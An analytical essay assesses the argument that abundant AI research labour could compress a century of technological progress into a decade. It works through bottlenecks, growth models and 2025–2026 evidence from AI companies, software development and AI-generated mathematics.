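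The example's starting date is optimistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect people to do much of the early building, so growth would be gradual at first. If the decade began at parity, half of it could pass before robots made much difference to laboratories.

### Waiting

A five-year experiment still takes five years if a project buys a second laboratory. If thinking takes up 60% of a research project's time and waiting for results takes up 40%, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. The project can become ten times as fast only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original time.

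Long experiments do not necessarily limit how many results a field produces, because laboratories can run many at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a fixed delay of a few years would postpone the century of progress without cancelling it. This is right when the experiments are independent. If 1,000 teams start five-year trials this year and 5,000 start them next year, 1,000 trials will finish in five years and 5,000 the year after.

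Delays slow progress more when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A trial that tests whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, so only two rounds fit in a decade. If the second drug's design depends on what went wrong with the first, adding researchers won't make room for a third round. They might find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, which would shorten each round, but they would first have to check it against patients who had been followed for years.

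Waits are shorter in AI research, though large training runs can still take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow AI progress. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run while the next one is under way, but nobody knows how far such improvements can go.

### Mathematics and drug trials

Nearly all of the work in pure mathematics is thinking or calculating, and it needs no samples or patients. Jones puts mathematics and software design among the fields that very capable AI could speed up enormously, and drug development and particle physics among those it might speed up modestly.

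To develop a cancer drug, researchers find a mutation that causes the disease, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, and find a compound that disrupts it. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI could do much of the early work. If that work took half of the total time and AI reduced it to almost nothing, each drug would still take about half as long to develop as it does now.

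MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields need not hold back overall progress, because it is an average across fields. But if the fast fields normally account for a fifth of all progress and the others don't speed up, the fast fields would have to advance 46 times as fast as usual for the average to rise tenfold.

Jones doubts that an ordinary average suits the economy. People need food, housing and medical care, and very cheap software can't replace them. When one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and it often makes up a smaller share of the economy, so later gains there add less to overall growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that this makes it hard to convert progress in separate fields into growth of total factor productivity.

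Suppose half of all fields advance 20 times as fast as before and the other half don't speed up. The ordinary average is a 10.5-fold speed-up. The harmonic mean is only 1.9-fold because it gives most weight to the slowest parts, and Jones considers it closer to how research tasks combine. If the economy combines fields the same way, doubling the pace of the slow fields would raise the overall speed-up to about 3.6-fold, while doubling the pace of the fast ones would hardly change it.

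## Does faster research lead to faster technological development?

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian rocket theorist, calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Satellites took longer still, and they affected productivity only after businesses found uses for them.

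Research, the development of working technologies, their adoption and measured output can speed up separately. The premises of the argument from quantity are about research results, but MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a century of progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which rises only when people use a technology. A cancer drug that no hospital offers doesn't raise TFP. Taken literally, "a century in a decade" means that the same workers and equipment would produce about 3.5 times as much after ten years, so most workplaces, as well as most laboratories, would have to change.

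Output can also grow quickly without faster research. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines could replace workers in production, including the production of more machines, economic growth would rise dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. They find that automating research alone has a less certain effect. In one of their examples, machines do all the work and land receives 5% of income. Output then grows 20 times as fast as total factor productivity (TFP), so even today's TFP growth of 1.25% a year would mean output growth of 25% a year.

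### How much growth comes from research?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research contributes less to growth than people assume. American total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 0.8% a year between 1988 and 2022, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 percentage points of that to research funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add about another 0.2 points for public research, based on a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens. On these figures, research accounts for half of TFP growth and about a fifth of the 1.9% yearly growth in labour productivity.

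About half of the growth in labour productivity came from giving workers more capital. Much of the rest came from better management, the spread of existing knowledge, and learning by doing, as when a factory gets better at making a product by making more of it. Adding researchers doesn't necessarily speed up any of these.

The standard model leaves out other sources of growth, because Bloom and colleagues estimated its difficulty parameter, β, as if research produced all TFP growth. The table shows what happens if research produced only part of that growth and the rest continues at its old pace. The lower rows use a higher β so that past research effort explains only the stated share of past growth.

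| Share of TFP growth due to research | Years' worth of progress in ten years, effort growing fivefold a year | Effort growing eightfold a year | Yearly growth in effort needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 279 | 388 | 2.2-fold |
| Half | 145 | 199 | 3.4-fold |
| A quarter | 77 | 105 | 7.4-fold |

If Erdil and Barnett's estimate of one half is right, the model overstates the gain by roughly a factor of two, but a century of progress in a decade is still possible at the growth rates projected for AI labour. The overstatement may be smaller, because the other sources of growth partly depend on research. Firms can't learn from making a product until someone invents it, and knowledge can't spread until someone discovers it.

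The estimate of one half may also be too low, because the data might miss benefits that spread beyond the firm or agency that paid for the research. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge this, but doubt that such benefits could make research responsible for most TFP growth, since TFP varies between countries and periods for many other reasons. Even on Bloom and colleagues' assumption that research explains all TFP growth, Erdil and Barnett calculate that 1% more research spending eventually raises output by only about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for 1% more labour.

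Erdil and Barnett nevertheless accept that AI that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth. They mainly argue that AI would add more by doing ordinary work. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They expect automation across the whole economy to speed up growth, perhaps to ten times its present rate or more, with most of the increase coming from outside formal research.

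They also expect AI to automate ordinary jobs before research jobs. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists require abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six is among the five most important. To do the whole job, AI would also need to handle equipment, coordinate with people and manage long projects. AI that could do all this could probably also do many jobs that are more routine.

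*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect that research on AI itself will be automated early. AI researchers are very well paid, so companies have a strong incentive to automate their work even if the first capable systems are expensive to run. Failed attempts are also acceptable in this work, which faces little regulation and is what AI companies know best. These reasons apply less clearly to medical research, however, and the argument that more AI research labour could speed up technology is about technology in general.

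If Erdil and Barnett are right about the order, researchers might contribute little to the acceleration. But new inventions would also reach firms that had already spent years reorganising around AI and had more AI labour available to put those inventions to use.

### When spending moves to the slow sectors

Sectors that progress quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming employed a large share of Americans in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of American GDP, largely because farmers became so productive.

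Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI research improves quickly, such as software, and half on services that it doesn't improve, such as care for the elderly. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two is 0.5, so that neither can easily replace the other. If the prices of the fast-improving goods fall as quickly as productivity in making them rises, total productivity changes as follows.

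| Productivity of the fast sector | Its share of spending | Total productivity | Total productivity if spending stayed evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 24% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 9% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3% | 3.8 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4 | unlimited |

A century of progress requires total productivity to rise about 3.5-fold, so the fast sector would have to become about 200 times as productive. After a hundredfold gain in that sector, doubling its productivity again would raise the total only from 3.3 to 3.5 times its starting level, whereas doubling the productivity of care work would raise it to 6.1 times. The maximum gain is also much lower for a smaller sector. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and by the same formula an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 4% richer.

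Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such bottlenecks "weak links" and build a model of the whole economy around them. The argument from quantity uses Charles Jones's formula for technological progress. In the weak-links model, people or machines can do each task, but no task can be left out, and σ between tasks is below 1. Machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do, so the economy grows mainly by moving tasks from people to machines. According to the model, if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth since then, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did.

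When Jones and Tonetti project these historical patterns forward, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in their model becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, because output can't explode until machines take over the last tasks holding it back. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call heroic.

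These projections don't directly contradict the argument from quantity, which applies once AI can do nearly all of a researcher's work. Jones and Tonetti's results depend on how soon that happens. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to the paper, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The forecast is higher mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links.

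The model does, however, give reason to doubt that automating research would raise TFP growth tenfold. Even if AI did all the cognitive work of research, people might still have to do much of the building, nursing and teaching. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of an earlier paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both ideas and goods. If AI automated only the production of ideas, those ideas would need to make the slow sectors faster, for example through better robots.

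Weak-link models may also understate the value of new products. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks that people have always done, so an invention in their model is a new way of doing an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox and plough. Much of the past century's progress consisted of things nobody could buy in 1925. Jones and Tonetti report that a version with new products gave many of the same predictions, but they leave a full treatment to later work.

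### The pace of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace of technological change depends on how fast society can adapt. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from a new AI method to its effects into four stages: developers find the method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better AI does not remove the limits that come from outside the technology.

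Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the costs of failing to modernise it are enormous and obvious. More research would help little, because better equipment already exists. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their work, adds that AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes endanger people, and that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

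People can also take up a product quickly without using it much. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, cites figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures describe the early spread of chatbots and may be a poor guide to inventions such as a cheaper battery, which a carmaker can adopt without its customers learning anything new.

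The effect of slow adoption on the argument depends on whether it imposes a fixed delay or limits how much change the economy can absorb each year. Suppose research effort grows fivefold a year and every invention takes five years to come into wide use. During the first five years, productivity rises only from inventions made before the decade began, adding five years' worth of progress. Over the next five years, the first results of AI research come into use, adding another 81 years' worth. The decade therefore brings 86 years' worth of progress into use, compared with 279 in the laboratory. With a three-year delay it brings about 160, and with a ten-year delay only the usual ten.

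A limit on how fast society can absorb new technology would hold back progress much more than a fixed delay. If firms, regulators and workers could absorb at most three times the usual amount each year, a decade could bring no more than 30 years' worth of measured progress, however many inventions were waiting.

Safety approval could both delay new technologies and limit how many are introduced each year. Suppose a regulator needs two years to review a medical device and has enough staff to approve 50 a year. If companies submit 500 a year, the first approvals still take two years, but the queue then grows by 450 devices a year. AI could help with the reviews, and the regulator could approve the most valuable devices first, but only if the law allowed it and officials trusted the AI's work.

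Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure either kind of limit for the economy as a whole. Past TFP growth already reflects ordinary delays in adoption, so subtracting them from a long-run forecast would count them twice. But this holds only for steady growth, because the historical data can't show how firms and regulators would cope with ten times as many inventions.

### How hard is each technology to build?

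An average also can't show which technologies would arrive. Epoch AI criticises forecasts that go straight from a huge population of capable AIs to technologies such as molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) or spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light, without estimating how much work each technology would take. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, so two civilisations with the same number of researchers could develop axes at the same time but nuclear weapons centuries apart.

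The essay proposes defining one technology precisely, stating what the AI workers can do, how many there are and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. The only public example it cites is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with plentiful robot labour, which he found could double in size within weeks. That result assumes that robots can do the building, so it is weak evidence about a world with many AI researchers and few robots.

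Engineers have sometimes made this kind of estimate successfully. Arthur C. Clarke described how satellites could relay signals around the world about 19 years before they did so reliably. By the essay's own account, its successful examples were chosen to make the point, and a full record of failures might look much worse. An estimate can also show that a technology is possible without showing when anyone will finish it.

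We don't need a theory of superhuman minds to estimate what a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build within a few years, so this approach suits the argument from quantity. More capable AIs could also build any technology that these AIs could build in that time. If these AIs couldn't build a technology, the estimate would show whether they lacked ideas, equipment or time.

### Technologies that matter without wide use

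MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields. The two-sector example shows that this reply is weak if progress means TFP. The reply is stronger if progress means the number and importance of working technologies, because an advance in computing then counts just as much even if hospitals haven't changed.

They focus on AI that does research because new technology has often created new dangers and political choices, but they don't assume that most AI will do research. They think faster technological progress would be enough to create most of these challenges, even without the rapid growth in factories and robots that they also expect. The challenges they list include new weapons of mass destruction. The first atomic bombs transformed international politics when only one country had them, even though they didn't raise output per worker.

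Military and intelligence agencies can adopt a technology without waiting for consumers, and rivalry gives them a reason to hurry. The Effective Altruism Forum reply to Erdil and Barnett argues that automating research on chips, cyberattacks and weapons could increase a country's power more than automating ordinary work would, even if automating ordinary work added more to economic growth. A reader commented that health is similar, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its effect on the economy.

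GDP may become a poor guide to technological progress. In a footnote, Epoch AI quotes the observation that full automation could bring explosive growth in every intuitive sense while measured real GDP growth fell. TFP growth below 13% would therefore not prove that technology had developed slowly.

Weak links also delay AI's benefits more than its dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that large economic gains require machines that can do the vast majority of tasks, whereas an attacker needs to break only one link. Someone with AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

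## What has the growth of AI labour done to research so far?

If AI labour is already speeding up research, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build AI, which have the best models and the most computing power. It should appear next in software and mathematics, where projects need little besides thinking and computation. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers all three and shows very large increases in code and proofs, but much smaller increases in finished results that someone has checked or used.

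### Inside AI companies

The most detailed account of AI labour in one company is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

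If each of those agent-days were worth a researcher's day, total research effort would be 4.1 times what the staff supply alone. With λ at 0.75, OpenAI's research would advance 2.9 times as fast. OpenAI does not claim such a speedup, and it expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity. Agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

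The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the figure can't show how much of the rise came from agents.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, as a security measure. The computing power that researchers used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if computing power still limited them.

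Anthropic calculated from its ratings of research and development tasks that its model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were running. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These findings are compatible. In Tadepalli's model of research as many tasks, with σ at 0.61, an AI that could do only 26% of the tasks would raise research effort at most 2.2-fold and the pace of progress at most 1.8-fold, however many agents the company ran. The comparison is rough because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, and may be able to do some of them itself. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings, and a model's rating of how much of a task it handled may be wrong.

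Measures of coding output show larger gains. According to a summary on the website TokenFeed of Anthropic's June 2026 essay, output in lines of code had risen eightfold, twice the gain Anthropic's staff had estimated. The company called the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement. One reason for the gap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

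All of these figures come from companies that sell the product they are measuring, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying records. The companies have a reason to overstate progress, to attract customers, and a reason to understate it, since reporting runaway progress would invite regulation. Any bias could therefore run in either direction.

An outside test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave a less favourable result. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another company's model went much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, the failures fit OpenAI's own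 record, in which agents do much of the building but make few of the decisions.

### From code to software that people use

Software has better data than any other field because developers record nearly every step of their work. They save changes in small bundles called commits. They open a pull request to ask colleagues to review a set of changes and add it to the main program, and they publish a release when a version is ready for users.

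In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows how much each kind of output rose once developers were using all three generations of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

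| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The measured rise was 180% for commits but 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages. From the way the gains shrink, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it.

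The estimate of 0.25 is well below the 0.61 that Tadepalli assumes between research tasks. If 0.25 applied to research in general, AI would have to be able to do about 98% of research tasks, instead of 88%, before unlimited AI labour could bring a century of progress in a decade. But the estimate comes only from software, in a period when developers were still learning to use the tools. Companies that had longer to reorganise might find ways around the slow stages.

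The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large app marketplaces and found that more new apps appeared from mid-2025, with the sharpest rises on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't be used to tell which.

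Developers choose when to start using AI, and they may do so just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this by matching developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks, and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Other changes from one year to the next could still affect the comparison. The data also came mostly from public projects, and much commercial software is private.

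*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one mid-sized software company using its private records. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, with no limit on their AI spending. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% to 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods probably understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more, because they attribute the company-wide rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than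 to AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers apparently did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But people reviewed a smaller share of the work. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is some evidence that quality held up, though this measure would not detect code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

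Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI, but the published ones tested early tools. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three trials covering 4,867 developers and found that an autocomplete tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. In a 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that experienced developers were 19% less productive when they worked with AI agents.

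The amount of work AI produces is a poor guide to how much it adds. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) used a trained program to recognise AI-written code in 30 million commits. It estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that American developers contribute, and that this has raised their contributions by 3.6%. Much of the AI's code presumably replaced code that people would have written anyway, so it would be a mistake to take 29% as AI's share of research effort.

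### Proofs by the hundred

The argument from quantity predicts early gains in pure mathematics, and they have been large. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems that had been open for many years. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per result but did not say how many attempts had failed.

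The true cost of each result depends heavily on how many attempts fail. If one in ten succeeded, each result would cost up to $20,000, still far less than a mathematician's annual salary. In another test, an agent that wrote its proofs in a form computers can check solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars a problem.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had tried to solve. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant, about one group for every eleven problems. The average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive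 chatbot service.

Problems with the proofs appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised fourteen others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found by then.

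By late November, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expected some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

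Checking the rest will take far more human time than the model took to produce it. If a "result" means one of the 372 groups, the successful work used the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro. An expert who needed a week for each manuscript would take fifteen years to read them all. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

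Lean removes much of this work, but only a mathematician can currently be trusted with the rest. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen later showed that the Lean proof does not match the one in the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*), so readers of the paper were studying an argument that no computer had checked. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

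A valid proof can also establish less than its announcement claims. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with other results. The blog is fiercely critical of OpenAI, but its objection rests on the text of the problem.

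According to the same post, other groups had set AI agents to write explanations of the Lean code within hours of its release. This favours the argument from quantity, because if agents can turn a checked proof into one that people can follow, more AI labour can ease part of the human bottleneck.

Claims that an AI result is new also need checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found published solutions that the person who maintains the list of problems had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The results of 2026 are much more substantial, but people still want to announce them early.

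### More papers across science

Outside AI, software and mathematics, the best evidence is about how many papers scientists write. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints (papers posted before peer review). Scientists who appeared to have started writing with language models then produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background.

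Before large language models spread, papers in more complex prose tended to be better. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written with AI, more complex prose tended to go with lower quality, so editors lost a quick way to judge which submissions deserved attention. The study depends on software that guesses which abstracts AI helped to write. Researchers may also turn to AI when they already have several papers to finish, which would make its effect on their output look larger than it is.

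AI may also make research less varied. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, apparently because scientists moved towards questions with plenty of data.

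Most of the AI in that study was specialised data-analysis software, which can't replace a researcher, and ambitious scientists were probably the first to adopt it. The threefold difference between scientists who used AI and those who didn't is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect. The narrowing of topics is more relevant, because if more AI labour goes mainly to questions that already have good data, it will duplicate more work than the same amount of labour spread evenly.

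### More agents or better agents?

None of these studies isolates the effect of having more AI labour, because the models improved while people were using more of them. He and colleagues tried to separate the two by estimating how much output jumped after each of three major model releases. As a check, they repeated the estimate for a made-up release in a month that had none, and found a jump as large as those after the real releases. Developers' use of AI was rising so steeply throughout that the method could not separate the effect of a better model from that of another month of growth in use.

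In OpenAI's records, agents' success rates on the tasks researchers gave them generally rose between January and July 2026, and the agents also worked more hours. Demirer and colleagues compare three generations of tools, so most of the increase they report comes from more capable tools.

The mathematical results suggest that the ability of each AI agent mattered more than the number of agents. Nearly all of the 722 manuscripts came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Running many copies let OpenAI attempt 4,000 problems, but each success depended on one copy's ability. Sutherland advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

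The Navier–Stokes result is closer to an example of progress from more AI labour. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI used a large swarm of agents, which took about 88 hours to find a solution. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI used their ideas and spent some $15 million on computing power. OpenAI denies the allegations. Nobody has reported what the same model achieved with a tenth as many agents, so we can't tell from this case how much the number of agents contributed.

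All these studies probably overstate the effect of having more AI labour, because the models were also improving. The gains in releases and in Anthropic's pace of progress were modest even with more AI and better AI combined, so the gains from more AI alone were probably smaller still. Controlled experiments that hold the model fixed and vary the number of attempts do isolate the effect of quantity, but only on short tasks with known answers.

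### Should the effect be visible yet?

The crossover arithmetic implies almost no visible effect worldwide until AI supplies a large share of research effort. If agents had doubled the research effort of a company with 5,000 researchers, they would have added 0.05% to the work of the world's ten million researchers. Both believers and sceptics should therefore expect national productivity figures to show no acceleration in 2026.

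Inside an AI company the prediction is different, because agents there already work more hours than people do. Suppose OpenAI's pace of progress, like Anthropic's, has less than doubled. With λ at 0.75, research effort must then have risen less than 2.5-fold, so each agent-day contributed less than half as much as a researcher's day. The shortfall could come from agents that fail or wait for instructions, or from the shortage of computing power for experiments. Adding agents will make up the difference if they simply get less done per hour, but not if experiments are the limit.

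It is hard to tell from the software company's spending whether the gains from AI are starting slowly or nearing a limit. A study by He and colleagues found that monthly spending on the main AI tool rose twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. At that rate, each doubling of spending brings only about 13% more pull requests.

But the same numbers also fit no diminishing returns. If AI's contribution began at 4% of what the developers produced alone and grew in proportion to spending, it would have reached 77% by April, and total output would have risen 1.7-fold. The two explanations imply different results only for further increases in spending. Another twentyfold rise would multiply pull requests by 1.7 again if returns are diminishing and by about nine if they are not, provided that people or AI could review them.
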